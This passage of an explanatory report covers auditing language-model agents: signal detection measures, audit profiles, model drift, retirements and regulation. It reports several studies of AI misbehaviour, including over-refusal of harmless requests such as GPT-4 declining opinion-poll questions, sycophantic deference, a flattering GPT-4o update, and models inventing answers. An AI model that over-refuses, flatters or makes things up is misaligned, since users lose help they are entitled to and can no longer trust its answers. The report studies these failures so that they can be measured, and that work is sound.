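The accuracy prompt made all eight models less sycophantic. It also raised the rate of cold replies in all eight, though the rise was statistically significant in only five. A test of sycophancy alone would have shown only the improvement. The balanced prompt reduced sycophancy by less, but without increasing cold replies. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote that prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well on other tests.

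These results show that, in late 2026, an instruction aimed at one property can still change another by tens of points. They don't replicate the Oxford result, because nobody retrained the models and the scores don't measure factual knowledge.

### How to recognise a threshold shift

Suppose the online shop's auditor asks the agent 100 questions with a false premise and 100 with a true one:

| | January | June |
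|---|---|---|
| Objects to a false premise (a hit) | 60 | 85 |
| Objects to a true premise (a false alarm) | 5 | 20 |
| Handled correctly, out of 200 | 155 (77.5%) | 165 (82.5%) |

The agent catches 25 more errors and its total score rises by five points. It also contradicts 15 more customers who were right.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to detect a signal from the readiness to report one. In this model, each question gives the agent some amount of evidence that the premise is false. False premises usually give more evidence than true ones, but the two ranges overlap. The agent objects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it object to more false premises (hits) and more true ones (false alarms), while the overlap stays the same.

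Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two ranges, measured in standard deviations. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas for sensitivity and for the position of the threshold, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For the shop's agent:

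January: d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.05) = 0.253 + 1.645 ≈ 1.90

June: d′ = z(0.85) − z(0.20) = 1.036 + 0.842 ≈ 1.88

Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.9 in both audits, so the agent discriminates no better than before. Its threshold for objecting has fallen from 0.70 to −0.10, where a positive number means reluctance to object. If the agent had reached 85 hits with only five false alarms, d′ would have risen to 2.68, and the auditor could report a real improvement.

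A threshold shift can still help or hurt the shop, depending on how many customer questions contain a false premise. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 real questions do. In January the agent would catch 30 of these and wrongly object to about 48 of the other 950. In June it would catch about 43 and wrongly object to 190. The total score gave too little weight to wrong objections because half the test questions had false premises, a far larger share than in real customers' questions.

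*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) offers a check that needs no formula. A rise in both hits and false alarms suggests a threshold shift, while fewer hits and more false alarms suggest lost sensitivity. The check can't detect a change in sensitivity that accompanies a threshold shift, so d′ is still worth calculating.

With 100 independent probes of each kind, the change in the shop's d′ has a 95% margin of about ±0.6. The threshold changed by 0.8, with a margin of about ±0.3, so that shift is clear, but the audit can't rule out a moderate change in sensitivity. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that assesses building damage, used a preset rule that counted a change in d′ of up to 0.10 as no change. The shop would need more than 4,000 probes of each kind to show that its change was within that limit.

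Very small differences in d′ may not mean much. The theory assumes that moving the threshold does not change sensitivity, but *Represented but misread* (2026) found that this holds only roughly for language models. Changes meant to move only the threshold also moved d′ by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

The formula also fails when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, recommends adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With no false alarms in 100 questions, F becomes 0.5/101, or about 0.5%. The paper also recommends including true statements that sound surprising, since these are the ones a suspicious checker gets wrong.

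### Threshold shifts between real models

An extreme threshold shift explains much of GPT-4's apparent collapse in accuracy at identifying prime numbers. Dong and colleagues found similar reversals in a test where models judge whether using a tool is wise in a given situation, such as using a humidifier in a dry room.

Mistral-Small-24B's threshold for approving an action was above the ideal in the 2501 release (+2.18) and below it in the 2506 release (−1.10). An operator who upgraded from 2501 to 2506 might have seen an agent that used to ask too often start acting when it shouldn't.

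On another benchmark, two models had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), although one rarely called a tool and the other called one most of the time. Dong and colleagues shifted the threshold for calling a tool in four models by adjusting their internal activity and then training the change in, with no significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to call tools and fell in those that had been too ready to, so the same adjustment can look like progress or decline depending on a model's starting threshold.

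A model's apparent threshold for approving an action can partly reflect a bias toward one answer word. When Dong and colleagues reversed the question so that "No" meant approving the action, they found that four of 16 models were close to neutral about acting but strongly inclined to answer "No". Auditors who use yes-or-no probes should reverse some of them to detect this bias.

Recent tests suggest that models usually object too little to false premises. In *RPCBench* (2026), which covers recommendation requests, 11 models caught 49.45% of faulty premises and wrongly objected to only 0.55% of sound ones. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) found that models made unwarranted corrections about 1% of the time in conversations about images. Models like these could object more often before false alarms became a serious problem, at least on ordinary premises.

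### Resisting pressure and accepting corrections

An agent that never gives way to users will also ignore those who are right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured both how models give way to wrong answers and how they ignore right ones. They suggested answers to models, half of them right and half wrong, and attributed them either to the user or to a credible source, such as a textbook.

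| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks far better if the audit counts only deference to users, but it also mostly ignored the credible source, including when the source was right. Instructions not to defer to the user lowered deference to both the user and the source together, with a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models.

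One could object that ignoring the source was often correct. Half of the source's answers were wrong, so Sonnet 5 must have adopted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues reply that a model can't know in advance which claims are true, so an auditor should judge the model by the support each claim had at the time. That standard suits the shop, which wants its agent to follow the workshop's repair schedule even though the schedule will sometimes be wrong.

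Training can cause the same over-correction. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user objects without evidence. They measured how often each model gave in, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after seeing a relevant note. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of giving in fell by 32.9 points on a fact-checking dataset, but its rate of correcting wrong answers fell by 53.7 points. The training reduced giving in for 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in nine of those 12 it also reduced at least one measure of learning from evidence.

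A method can appear to solve the problem by moving the threshold. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a method that stopped GPT-5.1 from accepting any wrong hints on 500 maths problems, while the model still accepted 88% of valid hints. With other methods, it accepted 7.8% to 11.4% of wrong hints and every valid one. Corrected for extreme rates, d′ is about 4.3 for the new method and 4.5 for the best of the others. Rates so close to 0% and 100% make these figures imprecise, but they don't show better discrimination. The model did answer more problems correctly with the new method (90.5%, against at most 86.1% with the others). When it rejected a valid hint, it worked the problem out again, so these rejections mainly added computation and did little harm to accuracy.

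*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones also depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. If an operator shortens replies between audit waves, the agent may seem more sycophantic when it only has less room to reconsider.

### Answering more and making fewer errors

An agent can avoid errors by declining to answer, so audits should score knowledge and caution separately. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both correctly described 38.8% of the people, places and things they were asked about. But Llama made things up 30.0% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%. Declining often also makes an agent less useful. GPT-5 mini declined 49.7% of the questions, and a shop's agent that declined at that rate would send about half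 of its customers to a human.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, measures caution by how often a model abstains on questions it can't answer correctly. Two of the three frontier models it compared nearly always guessed instead. The chatbots in NewsGuard's audits moved toward guessing when they stopped declining to answer.

Training a model to abstain more can do more than shift its threshold for answering. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded Qwen3 8B for avoiding false statements, and the model learned to decline mainly the questions it would have got wrong. On a test about obscure facts, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, whereas declining at random would have left it unchanged. The number of correct answers fell by less than 15%. If the model attempted nearly every question before this training, wrong answers per 100 questions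 would fall from about 78 to around 30, and right answers would fall by roughly three.

### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. An agent that refuses everything over-refuses, but it still scores perfectly on a test made up of harmful requests. The shop's agent would over-refuse if a stricter filter blocked a customer who wrote that a toaster had "burned" them.

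GPT-4's changes in 2023 show why an auditor needs to measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. By June, the share of sensitive questions it didn't answer directly had risen from 79% to 95%, which looks like better safety. But the share of opinion-poll questions it declined had also risen, from 2.4% to 77.9%. If the poll questions count as harmless, d′ fell from about 2.8 to 0.9, so the June model was worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. However, OpenAI may have wanted the model to keep its opinions to itself, in which case the poll questions are a poor control. The harmless requests in an audit should be ones that the operator definitely wants answered, worded as much like the harmful ones as possible.

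More recent work on warmth and safety has often measured only one side of the trade-off. Cheung and Yang found that ordinary warmth training made some small models easier to talk into harmful replies. They then rewrote the training conversations so that users were blunt and sceptical while the assistant stayed warm and calmed things down. Four models trained this way became warmer than the originals and gave fewer harmful replies. This suggests that the earlier harm came from the training conversations rather than from warmth itself. But the study's two safety tests consist of harmful or adversarial requests, so they don't measure whether the models also began refusing harmless ones.

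### Cases where both properties improved

A trade-off under one training method may disappear under another. Ma and colleagues trained some models only to resist pressure, and others both to hold firm against bare insistence and to change their answers when given evidence. The joint training improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 combinations. On questions about little-known people and things, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 46.9 points less often and used a note to correct itself 13.5 points more often. But joint training doesn't reliably improve both behaviours, as it failed to do so in the other seven combinations. Qwen3 8B, which was already hard to sway, improved on both in only one dataset.

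*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) compared two ways of making models less sycophantic. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples of resisting users, the models accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections. Models trained with SMART, which rewards useful reasoning steps, also resisted false claims but accepted 64.8% to 79.6% of valid corrections.

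Shi and colleagues tried matching the tone of replies to the subject, with direct replies for maths, firm ones for mistaken opinions and warm ones for distress. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies more often (89% instead of 81%), scored slightly higher for empathy and resisted users' opinions more often, although still only 9.6% of the time. But its score on programming problems fell from 43% to 32%, which an audit of only the three improved properties would have missed. The training examples came from datasets chosen to match the tests, so some of the gains may reflect practice.

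### Reporting a profile instead of one score

An average lets a gain on one property cancel a loss on another. The profile that Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend avoids this, and they tie each profile to a particular version and field of use. The shop's profile might look like this, with 100 probes per row in each wave:

| | January | June | 90% interval for the change | Largest fall allowed | Result |
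|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 84% | 90% | −2 to +14 | 3 points | Within limit |
| False premises corrected | 60% | 85% | +15 to +35 | 5 points | Within limit |
| True premises accepted | 95% | 80% | −22 to −8 | 5 points | Beyond limit |
| Valid corrections accepted | 88% | 70% | −27 to −9 | 5 points | Beyond limit |
| Replies rated courteous | 80% | 82% | −7 to +11 | 5 points | Undecided |
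| Average | 81.4% | 81.4% | | | |

The average hasn't changed, although the agent now contradicts many more customers who are right and ignores many more valid corrections. A weighted average would help only if the shop could say how many courteous replies make up for one wrongly rejected correction.

The shop should set the limits before the June wave, based on how much harm a change would do. If 950 of every 1,000 real questions have true premises, a five-point fall means the agent wrongly contradicts about 48 more customers, and the manager can decide whether that is tolerable. Calibration and anchoring need limits in their own units. The shop might allow the gap between confidence and accuracy to widen by five points and the anchoring index to rise by 0.1. Calibration needs its own row because a more accurate model can also be more overconfident.

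A property passes if its whole interval is inside the limit and fails if its whole interval is outside. If improving one property tends to make another worse, the two should sit in neighbouring rows, so that readers who see a large gain in one also check the other. The shop may still accept a new version that fails. It may decide, for example, that catching more false premises is worth the extra false alarms, but the report should record that as a decision and leave the limit unchanged.

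It is unclear whether courtesy fell by more than the five-point limit, because a fall of up to seven points is still plausible. The way to settle this is to use a larger sample rather than loosen the limit. With about 175 probes per wave, the same two scores would have been enough to rule out a fall of more than five points.

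## How long does an audit result stay valid, and who should repeat it?

The online shop's June profile may no longer be accurate in September, because the provider may have moved an alias to a new model and the agent will have three more months of notes in its memory. Facchini studied how audit results age more directly than most, by running the same audit three times over 13 months.

### One audit, three waves

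In Facchini's test, a model plays a venture capitalist who reads a short pitch for a language-learning tool and decides whether to invest and how much, in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university vary. Half of the founders studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest at Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Each of the 36 names suggests a gender and one of six origins. The names and universities form 216 combinations, and each model saw each combination 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model.

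The waves took place on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18–19 October 2026, and totalled 248,400 calls. Most were in the last wave, which used six pitches.

The first wave covered four models. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available under its old identifier. The other three became unavailable less than nine months after the first wave. Google and Mistral retired their models, and Together AI withdrew DeepSeek V3.1 from the service that Facchini used.

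GPT-4.1 invested in every founder in both years but gave more to those from elite universities. Facchini reports this preference as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. The preference fell from 0.47 to 0.37, or from about €17,000 extra per founder to €13,000. Nearly all of the fall came from the American pair, where Harvard's advantage over Utah shrank from €29,269 to €17,629. The British and Chinese pairs hardly changed.

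The prompts were identical in both waves, so their wording can't explain the change. But the first wave's logs don't include the model name that OpenAI returned, and OpenAI's billing history no longer covers that period. The evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the 2025 answers is the saved program, which requested that model. Even if GPT-4.1 did give them, the change could be either version drift or product drift.

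### Why only the joint test was significant

Facchini tracked nine effects: the preference for elite universities, the effect of gender, five origins compared with White American, and two university countries compared with the United States. Eight of the nine shrank over the year. For instance, the extra money for founders with French names fell from d = 0.30 to zero.

Several of these changes, including the fall in the elite preference, are significant if all 5,400 replies are treated as independent. A stricter test treats names as the independent units, because a model may respond to a particular name for reasons unrelated to origin or gender, and there were only six names per origin. In that test, the measured fall in the elite preference was 0.10, below the 0.18 that the audit could reliably detect. The French effect had a p-value of 0.015, which would be significant in a single test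 but not after Holm's correction for nine tests, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/9, or about 0.006.

A joint test checks whether the nine changes together are larger than chance would produce. Suppose nine independent effects each change by 1.5 standard errors, so none reaches the usual limit of 1.96. The joint test adds their squares to get 9 × 1.5² = 20.25, which is above 16.9, the value chance alone would exceed only one time in twenty.

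This is how Facchini could get p = 0.005 for the whole pattern even though no single effect survived correction. That p-value may be somewhat too small, because the standard formula for joint tests tends to exaggerate significance with only a few dozen independent units. Facchini used resampling to guard against this in the single tests, but seems to have used the standard formula for the joint test.

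### How much does a model move in five weeks?

As a yardstick for the change over a year, Facchini repeated the September 2026 test in October. Five models were still available under the same identifiers:

| Model | Elite preference in September (d) | In October (d) | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | No |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.51 | 0.57 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 | No |
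| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | Only if all replies count as independent |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | Yes |

GPT-4.1's elite preference changed ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks. That ratio is inflated, because chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.03 between two runs, and the October run happened to be within 0.01 of the other run in the five-week comparison. The effects of female and Latin American names changed about as much in five weeks as in the year, so there's no good evidence that either effect drifted.

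Claude Fable 5.1 moved further in five weeks than GPT-4.1 did in a year, even though the model name returned with each reply stayed the same. In Claude's October run, the first five repetitions took 48 minutes and the other 20 took 18, possibly because Anthropic changed how it was serving the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was unstable even within a single run, where its elite preference rose from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Facchini repeated the audit only once for each model, so nobody can tell whether Claude's change was lasting or an unusually large temporary fluctuation. The baseline for judging drift has to come from the model under test, because GPT-4.1's stability did not carry over to the other models.

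### What the successors did

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with the one its provider offered in September 2026. An employer or fund that upgraded would have moved to these successors:

| Original and successor | Elite preference (d) | Extra money for elite founders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 to 0.34 | €12,966 to €24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42 to 0.41 | €32,141 to €21,051 |
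| DeepSeek V3.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.24 to 0.77 | €31,421 to €75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411, Mistral Large 2512 | 0.23 to 0.51 | €24,084 to €19,691 |

Every model favoured elite graduates, but the overall pattern of nine effects differed between the two models in each of the four pairs. After correction for all the comparisons, only DeepSeek's preference for elite graduates changed clearly. Mistral's d doubled while its gap in euros shrank, because the new model's amounts varied much less. Reporting only one of these measures would have been misleading.

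DeepSeek's bias towards elite founders changed form between the original model and its successor. The original funded them 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. The successor funded them 33 points more often but gave only about €9,000 more. An audit that measured only the amounts paid to funded founders would have shown a big improvement.

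Only the OpenAI pair ran on the same day. The other three comparisons also span a year, so they can't separate the effect of a new model from anything else that changed in the meantime.

The last wave tested whether the preference depended on the pitch. Six models read six pitches, from bookkeeping software to second-hand children's clothes, and the preference was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for all three exceptions. The size of the preference still varied a lot between pitches, by a factor of 2.7 for Mistral.

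### A lasting bias and an expired measurement

Facchini uses these results to develop a theory of "evidence anchoring", about when an audit result can still serve as evidence. This depends on whether the property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on whether the organisation accountable for the model or someone else decides when it changes.

An ordinary audit works if an operator runs a downloaded model on its own machines, because the operator controls any changes to it. The difficulty arises when a provider controls the model and the property being audited belongs to the whole class. If the provider replaces the model, the new one will still have the property, but the audit evidence will be about the old one. The operator may then have to answer for its agent using measurements of a model it no longer runs.

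Facchini suggests that auditors test successive models from a provider and report what they share, or that providers give operators back some control through stable versions, fixed notice of changes and a model name in every reply. The model name doesn't always reveal a change, though, since Claude Fable 5.1 changed while its returned name stayed the same.

Auditing the class works only for properties that persist, and this study can't show how common those are. Facchini chose the elite preference partly because it was large and present in every model, and wrote the theory after collecting the first two waves. The preference persisted in the successors, which is real evidence, but only about one carefully selected property. Some other tendencies may also persist, such as the lean towards the user's inclination that Conlon and Schwardmann found in every model. Others don't, as the swings in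 Qwen's scores on common misconceptions show. The shop also usually needs to know how strong a tendency is in its own model. If it knows only that models in general accept some false premises, it can't tell whether this one accepts 15% or 40%.

### Repeating by the calendar or after a change

An annual audit is easy to plan and enforce. If changes happen at random times, each one goes undetected for six months on average under an annual audit and about six weeks under a quarterly one. Either schedule costs the same whether or not anything changes that year.

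Facchini argues for audits that a change triggers, such as a retirement notice, a redirected name or a new system fingerprint (a code that some providers return to identify the serving setup). The two schedules miss different things:

| What happens | Annual audit detects it | Triggered audit detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider announces a new model behind the name | Up to a year late | Promptly |
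| The provider changes its serving system without saying so | Up to a year late, if the effect lasts | Not at all |
| The agent slowly fills its memory with faulty notes | Up to a year late | Not at all |
| The operator rewrites the system prompt | Up to a year late | Promptly, if someone logs the edit |

The case in the second row is common. Facchini read the documentation and contracts of six companies and found that the companies generally give dates for model replacements and retirements but rarely for changes to how models are served. OpenAI, for instance, says only that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and can alter a model's output. Anthropic did date one such change, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

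A triggered audit can also come too late to be useful. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing the older model. An auditor who reacted that day could no longer run the older model, and could compare the two only with a baseline already on file.

Judging by the dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company released five new Opus models between February and September 2026. An operator who upgraded each time would have triggered five audits in eight months, while an annual schedule would have included at most one.

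The shop could combine the two by running the full battery before any announced change of model and after any edit of its own, and a short core of probes every month to catch unannounced changes. Its report should then give an expiry date, say three months away, and list the events that would end its validity sooner. One such event, a model's shutdown, is easy to watch for with OpenAI because its API now lists a shutdown date for models that have one, and a program can check that field every day.

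### What the rules require

New York City's Local Law 144 sets a time limit on bias audits of software that makes or substantially assists decisions about hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*). According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the audit covers race, ethnicity and sex, and the employer must publish the results. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

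Three of Facchini's four models were gone in under nine months, which is shorter than the year an audit result is meant to last. If an employer audited a tool built on GPT-4.1 in September 2026, the result would nominally be valid until September 2027, eight months after OpenAI plans to shut the model down.

The law also has narrow coverage and weak enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it above every other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city agency that enforces the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the agency had found one.

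The EU's AI Act instead requires a company that puts a high-risk system on the market, such as software for screening job applicants, to monitor it continuously for as long as it is in use. This duty has little force yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

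Systems on the market before those dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The clause doesn't define "significantly", so companies and regulators may well argue over whether a new underlying model counts.

The Act doesn't seem to set any notice period for changes to a model inside a high-risk system, as Facchini points out. However, the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a written agreement between the system's maker and the model's supplier on the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply. The maker could use that agreement to ask for advance notice of model changes.

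Neither law makes the shop audit its refund agent, so if it wants repeated audits it has to arrange them itself.

### How much notice do providers give?

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and perhaps two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. The table compares stated minimums with recent cases, mostly from Facchini:

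| Company | Stated minimum | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days |
| Google | None for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3½ months |
| Together AI (a host) | 2–3 weeks | DeepSeek V3.1: only a removal date |

OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice on GPT-4.1. It doesn't always fall short, since it gave GPT-5 and o3 exactly six months.

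The promises themselves can shrink. An older copy of the Claude retirement page, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, whose latest entry dates from September 2024, promised six months' notice for newer models and at least a year of guaranteed availability. By August 2025 the company was giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76 days. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model, and every one reserved the provider's right to change or end the service. (One author coded the documents, with a language model's help, so this reading has had no independent check.)

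The same model can stay available longer from one host than from another. Microsoft's *Model retirements* describes a retirement date 18 months after launch and a period of overlap with the replacement, though Microsoft can retire a model early over security or compliance problems. An operator that needs a long series of comparable audits might choose its host partly by how long it keeps models available.

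### Why not keep old models running?

Providers have reasonable arguments for retiring models. Anthropic says it does so to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI's *Deprecations* cites reliability, simpler choices for developers and declining use. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* reports that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The article adds that every extra model needs its own support, evaluation and safety monitoring. OpenAI (2026) announced the removal about two weeks ahead and made no change to the API at the time.

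Safety is the best argument against a blanket notice rule. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days in April 2025, and a 60-day notice requirement would have kept that version in use for two months. Urgent repairs justify skipping the notice period, but a provider could still publish what it changed and when on the same day, so that operators know to rerun their audits. Retiring a model because few people use it is seldom urgent, so longer notice of retirements would mainly cost the provider money.

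### Who can repeat an audit?

The provider knows most about the model. It knows when it has changed the weights or the serving system, and it may be the only party that can rerun a retired version. Anthropic has committed to keeping its old models' weights and acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies when a model is retired. But the provider doesn't normally test the shop's prompt, tools and memory together, and it has an interest in good results.

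The shop can test the whole agent every month, including a copy of its current memory. It can't see inside the provider's systems, and a manager who has just paid for an upgrade may be reluctant to find fault with it. It still makes sense for the shop, as operator, to do the routine audits, because nobody else knows when its settings change. Facchini wants operators to choose fixed versions where they exist and to treat a retirement notice as a reason to audit instead of leaving it to the IT department.

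An outside auditor is more independent but depends on others for access. It can buy API calls, but the operator keeps the agent's memory and logs. Once a provider retires a model, the auditor may have only the replies it saved. OpenAI says some developers can arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, which could help a well-funded auditor. An outside check once a year and before a major change of model would test whether the shop's own monthly results are sound.

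Regulators have the strongest powers but the least day-to-day contact with an agent. For the systems it supervises, the European Union's AI Office may order a company to provide access and keep documents, and may itself inspect the company's premises and appoint independent auditors. It mainly supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A hiring tool that a small firm builds on another company's model would usually fall to national authorities. Regulators can't rerun every audit, but they could require companies to keep the dated records that someone else would need to repeat one.
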